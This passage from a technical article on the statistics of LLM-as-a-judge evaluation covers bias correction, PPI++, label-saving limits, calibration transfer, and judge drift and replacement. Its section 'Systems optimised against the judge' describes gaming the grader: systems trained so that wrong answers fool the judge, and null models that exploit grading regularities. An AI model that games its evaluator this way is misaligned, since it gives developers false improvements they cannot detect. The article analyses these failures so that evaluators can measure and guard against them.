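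For pass-or-fail labels, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent to this estimator in large samples. Maximum likelihood, which fits the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity together, is also equivalent in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained form of maximum likelihood for judges. Chen and colleagues also prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than even the original PPI unless the judge is perfect.

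Their formulas give the following standard uncertainties for a true pass rate of 0.714, with 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones. In the last column, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60.

| Method | What the labelled and judged answers must share | *J* = 0.70 | *J* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Pass rate | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Judge's error rates on good and on bad answers | 0.039 | 0.19 |
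| PPI | Average difference between verdict and label | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| PPI++ or efficient estimator | Pass rate and error rates | 0.025 | 0.032 |

With the better judge, PPI++ reduces the uncertainty from 0.032 to 0.025. Labels alone would need about 330 examples to match that, instead of 200. With the weaker judge, PPI++ makes almost no difference. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, PPI++ is essentially never worse than using the labels alone, although the choice of λ is itself uncertain when there are very few labels. Fiedler warns against relying on PPI++ to make up for a bad judge and recommends more caution about every estimate when *J* is low. With a bad judge, the uncertainty stays bounded only because PPI++ stops using the judge.

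### Which answers people should label

Every condition in the table holds if the evaluator labels a random sample of the answers the judge will grade. The methods give different estimates when the labelled answers come from elsewhere, such as an older test set. Suppose that 75% of the labelled answers truly pass but only 50% of the new ones do, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 and 0.80. The judge passes 72.5% of the labelled answers and 55% of the new ones. Rogan–Gladen recovers the true 50%. The original PPI gives 57.5%, and PPI++ gives about 65% because it relies most on the labelled pass rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true pass rate was 50% and the labelled answers' rate varied from 25% to 75%.

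Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. They point out that evaluators often collect labels once, while new outputs keep arriving with different pass rates. However, their argument holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and the answers often change along with the pass rate. If a new system's wrong answers are more convincing, the judge will probably pass more of them, and the earlier estimate of its specificity will be too high. Using one calibration for several systems also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for each.

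Lee and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can also vary with the length or style of an answer. They suggest calibrating the judge separately on short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate and then combining the results. This handles a change in the mix of lengths but leaves fewer labels for each group. Labeling a random sample of the current outputs is safer where the budget allows, and PPI++ then uses those labels most efficiently.

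With Rogan–Gladen, the evaluator can also decide how many good and bad answers to include. Lee and colleagues label a small pilot set first, then give more labels to the class that contributes more uncertainty. For high sensitivity and specificity, their rule is approximately

*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)].

In the first example, this means about 75 bad and 125 good answers instead of 100 of each, which reduces the standard uncertainty only from 0.040 to 0.039. The gain is larger for systems with very high or very low pass rates. But people usually have to label an answer before they know which class it belongs to, so the rule is most useful when an evaluator already has a large labelled collection and needs to run a judge on part of it.

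### Tests on simulated and real verdicts

Lee and colleagues first tested their intervals on simulated data, where they knew the true pass rate. The simulated judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Each simulation used 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled answers for calibration, and they ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few pass rates where the errors happened to cancel.

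The intervals are adjusted for small samples by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of labelled answers and making a similar change to the judged answers. Without this adjustment, a judge that made no mistakes on 20 labelled answers would be treated as certain to make none later. In the example with 100 answers of each class, the adjusted 95% interval runs from about 64% to 80%.

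Lee and colleagues then used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs for six models. Each of 100 random splits assigned 10% of the votes to calibration and 90% to testing. Correction reduced the bias in the win rates for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the win rate from the human votes in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

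These splits test the statistics under favourable conditions, because the calibration and test pairs come from the same data. They cannot show whether the error rates would hold for a new model. They also count each vote as correct, although another user might have preferred the other answer.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Arena was good enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat using the same number of human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, a different benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, so whether a judge is worth using depends on the task as well as the model.

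Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on newer Arena data. They took three sets of 414 to 494 votes between Claude Opus 4 and another model, treated 10% of each as labelled, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The estimated values of *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
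| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals are so wide that they are almost useless, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. The PPI++ intervals look much better, but the human votes alone would give an interval only 0.24 to 0.26 wide. That width comes from the usual formula, with 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set and a win rate near 50%, as in all three comparisons. PPI++ was therefore the best way to use these judges, but there is no sign that it improved on using the human votes alone.

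### Ratings and continuous scores

The same correction works for ratings if the evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a confusion matrix. Each column of this matrix describes the answers with one true rating and gives the share of them that receives each possible rating from the judge. Multiplying the matrix by the true distribution of ratings gives the judge's average distribution, so

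true distribution = (confusion matrix)⁻¹ × judge's distribution.

This corrects the share of answers at each level without assuming equal steps, although a mean rating still requires an agreed spacing.

The matrix needs many more labels than a pass rate does. With six levels it has 30 independent entries, compared with two for pass or fail. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rates 1,000 conference papers on six levels and tends to avoid the extremes, with 200 labelled papers for calibration. These are averages over ten repetitions:

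| Rating | True number | Judge | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Reject | 150 | 127 | 150 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 322 | 280 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 312 | 265 |
| Accept | 200 | 157 | 195 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43 | 57 |

The correction brings four of the six counts much closer to the truth but barely improves the counts for "weak reject" and "strong accept". The corrected counts also vary between repetitions, which the averages don't show. The reported standard errors imply that the corrected number of weak accepts in a single repetition would typically differ from its average by about 37 papers. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare levels, or assuming that the judge is never wrong by more than a level or two.

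If the judge's score is on a continuous scale, the evaluator can fit a curve that converts it into an expected human score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher judge score never means a lower expected human score. Suppose equal numbers of labelled answers have judge scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their average human scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The two middle averages are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their mean, 0.45, which leaves the overall average at 0.5.

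In a two-stage version, the evaluator combines the judge's score with other features, such as answer length, into a single index, then fits the rising curve to that index. If a judge gives long answers an extra point regardless of quality, the two-stage version can remove much of that advantage. Including length made the rankings of systems more accurate in Landesberg and Narayan's experiments.

They also had to account for uncertainty in the curve, because it was fitted to a small set of labels. In 50 repetitions, 95% intervals around the uncorrected scores never contained the reference value. When they estimated how much the curve changes if part of the labelled data is left out, the intervals contained the reference value 70% to 89% of the time. This rose to about 95% when they corrected the average error left on the labelled answers, resampled the data many times and refitted the curve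 each time. When only 5% of the answers had labels, uncertainty in the curve made up more than half of the total variance.

The experiments covered 4,961 Arena prompts and five systems, but the reference scores came from GPT-5 rather than from people. The results show that the method can recover an expensive judge's average scores from a cheap judge's scores. Human scores might relate less regularly to a judge's scores. A curve that is right on average can also still be wrong for a particular kind of answer.

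Chen and colleagues' efficient estimator also extends to ratings. It replaces each of the judge's ratings with the average human score of the labelled answers given that rating. In their simulations, this produced narrower intervals than PPI++ when human scores did not rise in equal steps with the judge's ratings. PPI++ still had the right coverage, but it multiplies every rating by the same λ, so it cannot adjust for uneven steps.

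### The limit on saving labels

With unlimited judged answers, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by about ρ², expressed as a percentage. In the first example, ρ² is 0.48, so using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 48%.

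Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased estimator can do better from the same random sample of labels and verdicts. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed.

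In a hypothetical test, a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges each agree with the true labels on 90 of the answers.

| Judge | Good answers it fails | Bad answers it passes | ρ² | 100 labels plus the judge are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 180 labels |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 125 labels |
| Passes everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 labels |

When most answers are good, a judge can agree with nearly all the human labels without finding a single bad answer. If 10 of 100 answers are bad, a judge that passes every answer agrees with 90% of the labels. A strict judge that fails all ten bad answers and ten good ones also agrees with 90%, but only half of its "fail" verdicts are right. An agreement rate of 90% is therefore a poor guide to how many human labels a judge will save.

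The theorem assumes that people choose the answers to label at random and that the method treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which prompts are difficult for it. Comparing the judge's agreement to the system's score is most informative when grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, Dorner and colleagues prove a limit of 2/ε instead of 2. A judge with a tenth as many errors could in principle make 100 labels as useful as 2,000. But judges often fall far short of this limit. In the first example, the judge makes 45% as many mistakes as the system, which would allow a factor of 4.4, but the actual factor is 1.9.

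Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings on real data from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but Llama-3.1-405B still saved less than half of the labels when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5. For such non-binary scores, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for PPI++, not for every unbiased method.

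Better models do not remove the limit, since the systems people most want to evaluate improve along with the judges. Savings on human preferences also appear small with newer judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human choices on 55,000 Arena comparisons. If its errors were evenly balanced and people chose each side equally often, ρ² would be about 0.13, which would save about one label in eight. The paper also trains a classifier to predict when the judge will agree with people, so that the estimate can leave out the judge's less useful verdicts.

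Choosing which answers to label is another way around the theorem. Evaluators can divide the questions by subject and estimate each subject separately, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with GPT-4 grading two stronger models, and the factor stayed below two in every subject. With adaptive methods, evaluators choose after each label what people should assess next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a judge can then reduce how often evaluators need to sample costly or poor systems to rank them with a given precision. However, the rate of human labelling could fall towards zero only with a perfect judge.

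Larger savings in human labels are most likely where grading is much easier than doing the task, as when a judge checks the result of a long calculation against a known answer. A judge can also save many labels when evaluating a weak system that a company wants to use for its low cost.

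## Whether a calibration holds for other systems and later dates

Correcting a pass rate with earlier labels assumes that the judge errs as often on the answers it grades now as it did on the labelled ones. This assumption can fail if the answers or the judge have changed.

### Reference materials that behave unlike ordinary samples

Medical laboratories have a similar problem with their reference materials. Cytomegalovirus is dangerous to transplant patients, and many hospitals start treatment when the amount of virus in the blood passes a threshold. WHO supplies a freeze-dried virus standard so that different tests can give comparable results. Jones, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, diluted this standard in blood plasma and in whole blood, and the reading in whole blood was lower by a factor of about 2.5.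 Samples from 20 patients, diluted in the same two ways, gave nearly equal readings.

A laboratory that calibrated its test with the standard in whole blood would correct for the low reading and then report patients' results about 2.5 times too high. This would happen even with a correct reference value and a careful comparison, because the standard reacts to whole blood in a way that patients' samples do not. Jones and colleagues therefore calibrated their test with the standard in plasma.

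A reference material is commutable if a given amount of the measured substance produces the same response in the material as in routine samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that commutability always relates to a particular pair of measurement procedures. A material that is commutable for one pair may not be for another.

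To test commutability, laboratories measure routine samples and the reference material with both procedures. An older rule accepts the material if its results fall within the range predicted from the routine samples. Linsinger and colleagues point out that when the routine samples' results are very scattered, this range becomes so wide that almost any material passes. Under a newer rule, the laboratory first decides how large a discrepancy it can tolerate. The material passes only if the whole confidence interval for the discrepancy lies within that limit, and the result is inconclusive if the interval crosses it. When they tested three blood materials for metals, every result for cadmium and thallium was inconclusive.

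For a judge, the two procedures are human labelling and the judge's grading. The labelled answers are the reference material, and a new system's answers are the routine samples. The labelled answers are commutable if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. An evaluator can check this only by having people label some of the new system's answers.

### One calibration for two models

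Fiedler tested what happens when evaluators skip that check. He graded two models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. He used a random third of the questions for calibration. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' pass rates, as a company might if it had labels for its current model but not for a challenger.

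These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | −0.242 |
| Specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | −0.047 |
| Youden's *J* | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |

Gemma 3 was the better model by about 5 percentage points, but the corrected figures put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. The raw pass rates had also wrongly ranked it lower, and the correction increased the error.

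The reason is the division by *J*. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the true difference in accuracy is multiplied by *J* in the raw pass rates, and dividing by *J* recovers it. Here the division gives −0.127/0.382 = −0.33. But most of the raw difference came from the judge, which failed a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's, and the division made that artefact 2.6 times larger.

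Fiedler derives the resulting error in the pass rate of a model that borrows another model's calibration:

error = [θ × Δ*q*₁ − (1 − θ) × Δ*q*₀] / *J*

Here θ is the model's true pass rate, Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are its sensitivity and specificity minus those of the model that supplied the labels, and *J* is calculated for that second model. For Gemma 3 in biology, the error is (−0.185 + 0.011)/0.382, or −0.46, which accounts for most of the gap between 0.244 and the true 0.766. The interval doesn't include this error because it reflects only chance variation in the samples. More labels for Qwen would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the error.

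Replacing the formula with PPI++ doesn't help if the labels still come from only one model. Fiedler proves that PPI++ must then use a λ of 1/*J*, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Separate labels for each model remove the mismatch, but with a *J* of 0.094 the Rogan–Gladen interval for the difference was −0.635 to 0.528. PPI++ with separate labels gave the correct sign, but its estimate was 0.149, and its interval of 0.059 to 0.237 narrowly excluded the true value. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, so Gemma's lead on the calibration questions was probably larger by chance.

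Both judges had a sensitivity of 0.746 for Gemma 3 in biology, so the cause may lie in Gemma's answers. Fiedler told the judges to accept reasoning only if it was accurate and sufficient, but the reference label recorded whether the final option was correct. Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would have a low sensitivity for a model that often picks the right option after insufficient reasoning.

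### Why mathematics failed too

Fiedler proposes checking each model's *J* and the difference between the two values before sharing a calibration. In biology, this check gives a clear warning. In mathematics and engineering, the intervals for the difference in *J* include zero, but sharing gave wrong answers in most cases.

| Subject | Judge | Difference in *J* | True difference in accuracy | Estimate from shared calibration |
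|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) | +0.003 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) | +0.003 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | −0.104 (−0.245 to 0.038) | +0.012 | +0.208 (0.122 to 0.319) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | −0.062 (−0.176 to 0.047) | +0.012 | +0.029 (−0.046 to 0.108) |

The interval for mathematics with Mistral Large includes zero, but the data are also compatible with a gap in *J* of 0.25, so they don't show that the difference is zero. Under the newer commutability rule, the evaluator would have had to call this result inconclusive unless a gap that large was tolerable. The models were almost tied, so even a small error was enough to produce a false winner.

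Checking *J* alone is also a mistake, because *J* gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. In mathematics, both models were right about 74% of the time, so by Fiedler's formula a gap in sensitivity causes almost three times as much error as an equal gap in specificity. With Mistral Large, each gap was 0.060, but only the interval for sensitivity excluded zero (−0.099 to −0.021). In engineering, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.055 higher for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and its specificity was 0.159 lower. These gaps partly cancel in *J*, but both raise Gemma's pass rate. An evaluator would do better to put both gaps into the formula and check whether the resulting error, with its uncertainty, is tolerable.

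This would require human labels for every new system, which sharing a calibration was meant to avoid. For judges with continuous scores, Landesberg and Narayan suggest a check that needs no new labels. They report the share of a new system's scores that fall outside the range of the labelled ones, where the calibration curve has no data. This can reveal an obviously unsuitable calibration, but scores inside the range may still mean something different for the new system.

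### Hard for people and hard for judges

Even when all the answers come from the same systems, the choice of which ones to label matters. A producer who keeps only texts on which people agree may not be selecting texts that are easy for the judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found little connection between how much people agree on a text and how easy it is for the judge.

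They used 1,600 summaries of news articles, which eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries. Cong and colleagues fitted an extended Rasch model separately to the people's and the models' ratings:

ln[*P*(*c* + 1)/*P*(*c*)] = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold for *c* + 1

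The left-hand side is the log-odds of giving the next higher rating instead of *c*. The fitted model predicts an average rating for each rater, summary and criterion. A summary is hard to rate on a criterion if the actual ratings are, on average, far from these predictions. Low quality alone doesn't make it hard, because the model already accounts for quality.

People's and models' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of hardness correlated at only 0.145. When Cong and colleagues compared just the three human experts with the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. Consistency was the hardest criterion for the models. With each group's median as the dividing line, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

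Checking a summary against its article takes many small comparisons, which may explain the result for consistency. Part of the weak correlation may come from noise, since each human hardness value is based on only eight ratings. The correlation rises to 0.28 when the four criteria are averaged. The models were small by current standards, and all the summaries came from one benchmark. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat human agreement on an item as a sign that the judge will be reliable on it. A calibration set restricted to clear cases could contain too many or too few of the cases that the judge gets wrong.

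### Systems optimised against the judge

AI developers train and select systems to raise their scores, often using the same judge that later evaluates the result. Unlike the length of a steel rod, a system's answers can therefore change because of how they will be measured, in exactly the ways the judge doesn't detect.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and half of a system's answers are good. The raw pass rate is 55%, which the formula corrects to 50%. The developer then trains the system against the judge. Half of the system's answers are still good, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.60. The raw rate rises to 65%, which the formula, still using the old specificity, corrects to 64%. The developer would see a false improvement of 14 points and could not detect the error from the judge's verdicts.

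The extreme case is a system that gives the same answer to every question. Usami and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which such null models got high scores by exploiting regularities in how judges grade. If the judge in the example passed that answer every time, the corrected pass rate would be 114%, an impossible value that would at least make the error detectable.

This effect can occur without training. In best-of-*N* selection, the system writes several answers and a judge picks one. Suppose 30% of a system's answers are good, and the judge from the example picks at random from those it passes. Out of 100 answers, it passes 27 good and 14 bad ones. With 16 independent attempts at a question, at least one nearly always passes, so the judge's pass rate for the selected answers is almost 100%. Selection has raised the share of good answers from 30% to only 66%, but the judge can't measure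 this improvement because it has already passed the remaining bad answers, which makes its specificity on them zero.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on 1,920 programs, 16 per task, with unit-test results as the reference. Selecting programs by judge score produced a gap between the verdicts and the test results for judges from several model families. The direction of the error in a judge's score depended on whether its instructions were lenient or strict. Having judges commit to their own solution first helped those that could solve the task but hurt the smallest judge, which could not.

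Picking the best of several answers is also harder than picking the better of two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges picked the verified answer less often when it was presented with four to seven faulty alternatives than when it was presented with one. Some of this loss is unavoidable. A judge that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank the verified answer above all of six alternatives only 53% of the time.

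Even a judge without any systematic weakness overstates the score of the selected candidate, because that candidate won partly through lucky errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the effect for a harmful change whose true loss equals the standard uncertainty of its measurement. Suppose both are 2 percentage points and the developer adopts the change only if it appears to help. The change appears to help about 16% of the time, and the measured result is then 3 points too high on average, so a loss of 2 points looks like a gain of 1. Measuring the winner again on new questions removes this error, but if the same judge grades the answers, it will still pass the kinds of bad answer that it passed before.

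Light optimisation against a judge may do little harm. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared revising research proposals for a particular judge over six rounds with revising them generically. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.17 to 0.30). This rules out a large effect in their setting but is weak evidence about training over thousands of steps.

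### Judges that grade their own answers

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model, can produce the same mismatch in error rates without any optimisation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names reduced the effect by only about 8%. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own.

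Other tests found a weaker preference for the judge's own model family, or none. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found modest leniency, but this didn't substantially change how the models compared. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect after subtracting the human rating of the same answer and the average effect among judges from other families. Its estimates for three families were between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 was no more likely than Mistral Large to accept Gemma 3's correct answers.

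The methods may explain part of the disagreement. The models on an outside panel can share preferences, so a judge that differs from the panel isn't necessarily wrong. A judge may also rate its own family's answers higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers use tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from quality. For an evaluator, the average effect matters less than the effect for the particular judge and systems being used, which separate calibrations would measure.

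### What identifies a judge

The judge can also change while the systems stay the same, and its model name may not show the change. Usami and colleagues describe the name a hosted service returns as the service's own declaration, "not a verified weight digest". A digest is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if any weight changes. People who run an open-weight model can compute the digest themselves, but customers of a hosted service have to trust the provider. Zhang and Yang warn that even a dated snapshot does not guarantee frozen weights.

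A judge with fixed weights can still give different verdicts on the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. Serving software may change that order between runs. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then differ too. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* warns that its open-weight model gives different outputs from run to run, even at zero temperature on identical hardware. That model extracts answers from text instead of grading them, but a judge runs on the same kind of software.

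A judge can be calibrated even if its outputs vary from run to run, but its sensitivity and specificity are then averages over runs. To handle this variation, MedVision treats the saved outputs as the official record and labels each one with a fingerprint of its prompt, so that nobody mixes results from different prompts. If a provider withdraws a model version, nobody can repeat the calibration or grade another answer with that version, and only the saved outputs remain.

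### What changes when a newer model replaces the judge

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audited Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets. Of 18 steps from one judge to the next, only two gave a significant gain in accuracy after correction for multiple tests. Both gains came from moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and by a smaller amount on Arena votes. None of the MiniMax releases differed significantly from the one before.

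Stronger judges were less biased, but still biased. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Majority votes helped little, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. The majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

An old calibration may not apply to a new judge with similar accuracy, because two equally accurate judges can make opposite kinds of error. Zhang and Yang looked for changes in scoring by having old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They fixed the weights and kept the prompts the same.

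| Change of judge | Average score on the main pool | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part of that change beyond repeat-run variation | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, not significant | 39% | 35 points | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points | 86% |

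Gemma's average score changed little, but the new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. Subtracting a constant from its scores would therefore correct neither group. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific assessment of each one. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, and the model scored code reviews normally. The fault was specific to one combination of model, prompt and task, so a calibration has to cover the whole configuration.

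Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before replacing a judge. If the new judge gives most items the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If the ranking of the items changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, the evaluator should regrade earlier items or keep the old judge. Recalibrating the scores is enough only if they have shifted without changing the ranking.

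The rule's thresholds were chosen after much of the data had been seen, then tested on two further replacements. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 48 check items showed a shift of 0.45 standard deviations towards strictness, and the rule recommended calibration. The shift on the main pool was 0.73, so the check had identified the right kind of change but underestimated its size. The two versions disagreed on whether a proposal met the acceptance threshold in 33% of cases, and calibration reduced this to 19%. For Gemma, the check had overestimated the shift, which was 0.30 on the check items and 0.11 on the pool. Check items also have to be commutable, and deliberately constructed ones may not be.

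### Checks on a schedule

An evaluator who plans to replace a judge has time for such a test, but a hosted judge may change without notice. If a product's average score then falls, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

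The evaluator also needs a limit beyond which a shift counts as real. Evaluators commonly run a significance test at the 5% level after every new score, but repeating the test over hundreds of scores makes a false alarm much more likely. In Li's simulations with no real shift, such a test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets part of it that the next score will be further from the human label, in a given direction, than earlier scores were. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, the level that triggers an alarm. There are ten stakes, one for each direction on each of five grading criteria, so the total probability of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

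To test the method on a real change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of answers. With 200 check items and one regrading for every five new answers, the monitor detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. The median delay was about 500 answers. With 50 check items and one regrading for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. Average scores changed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so detecting such small changes seems to require many checks.

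In another test, Li made the judge's prompt stricter, which made the product appear worse. The rule attributed the apparent decline to the judge if the check items raised an alarm no later than 300 answers after the product's alarm. It did so correctly in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. In the other ten runs, the developer would have looked for a fault in a product that might have been fine.

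Li's monitor tracks average differences, so it could miss a change like Gemma's, where being stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones can cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also comparing the judge's current ranking of the fixed items with its earlier one. They recommend control charts for the judge's differences from the human labels. One such chart, the CUSUM, adds up successive deviations, so a small but persistent shift eventually pushes the total past the limit.

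People have to label new items to find out whether the answers have changed, because fixed items cannot show this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that checks its judge this way every week on about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer products. Several people label each explanation, and the majority label is the reference. The judge fails if its agreement with that reference is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. If it fails, the team revises the rubric, reviews the new version by hand and keeps the old one as a fallback.

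This limit is loose when raters disagree widely, because the standard deviation is then large. It tests whether the judge is about as good as a person, not whether its error rates have changed, so a judge could become lenient enough to make an earlier correction wrong and still remain within the limit. The revised judge also needs a new calibration, and because the team adds the weekly labels to its tuning data, that calibration needs different labels.

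Recalibrating after a change of judge takes less work than the first calibration. Fiedler notes that the new judge can grade the existing labelled answers, so people need not label them again as long as those answers still represent what the judge will grade. If a scheduled check fails, the pass rates measured since the last successful check are in doubt, as are the weights from a scale found out of tolerance. A seller can't reweigh goods that customers have taken home, but an evaluator who has kept the graded answers can grade them again with the recalibrated judge.

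## Calibrating one judge against another

Regrading answers is easy, but a hosted model charges for every verdict, so developers often let a cheap judge grade everything and use a strong judge to check it. In Li's monitoring system, the strong judge costs eight times as much per verdict and grades only a sample of the answers. If people have calibrated the strong judge, this looks like the chain of weights that links a shop scale to the kilogram, with the cheap judge as the scale and human labels as the kilogram.

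### Multiplying error rates along the chain

Suppose the strong judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones, so its *J* is 0.80. The cheap judge agrees with 90% of the strong judge's passes and 90% of its fails, so its *J* relative to the strong judge is also 0.80. Out of 100 good answers, the strong judge passes 90 and fails 10. The cheap judge passes 81 of the 90 and 1 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 0.82. The same calculation for bad answers gives a specificity of 0.82. The cheap judge's real *J* is therefore 0.64, which is 0.80 × 0.80.

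The *J* values multiply at every link, so a third link of the same quality would reduce *J* to 0.51. For ratings, the evaluator multiplies the confusion matrices instead. Uncertainty also grows along the chain. If each sensitivity and specificity is estimated from 100 answers, each *J* of 0.80 has a relative standard uncertainty of 5.3%, and the product of two has 7.5%. To correct a pass rate across two links, the evaluator divides by 0.64 instead of 0.80, which increases the sampling error carried over from the raw rate by 25%.

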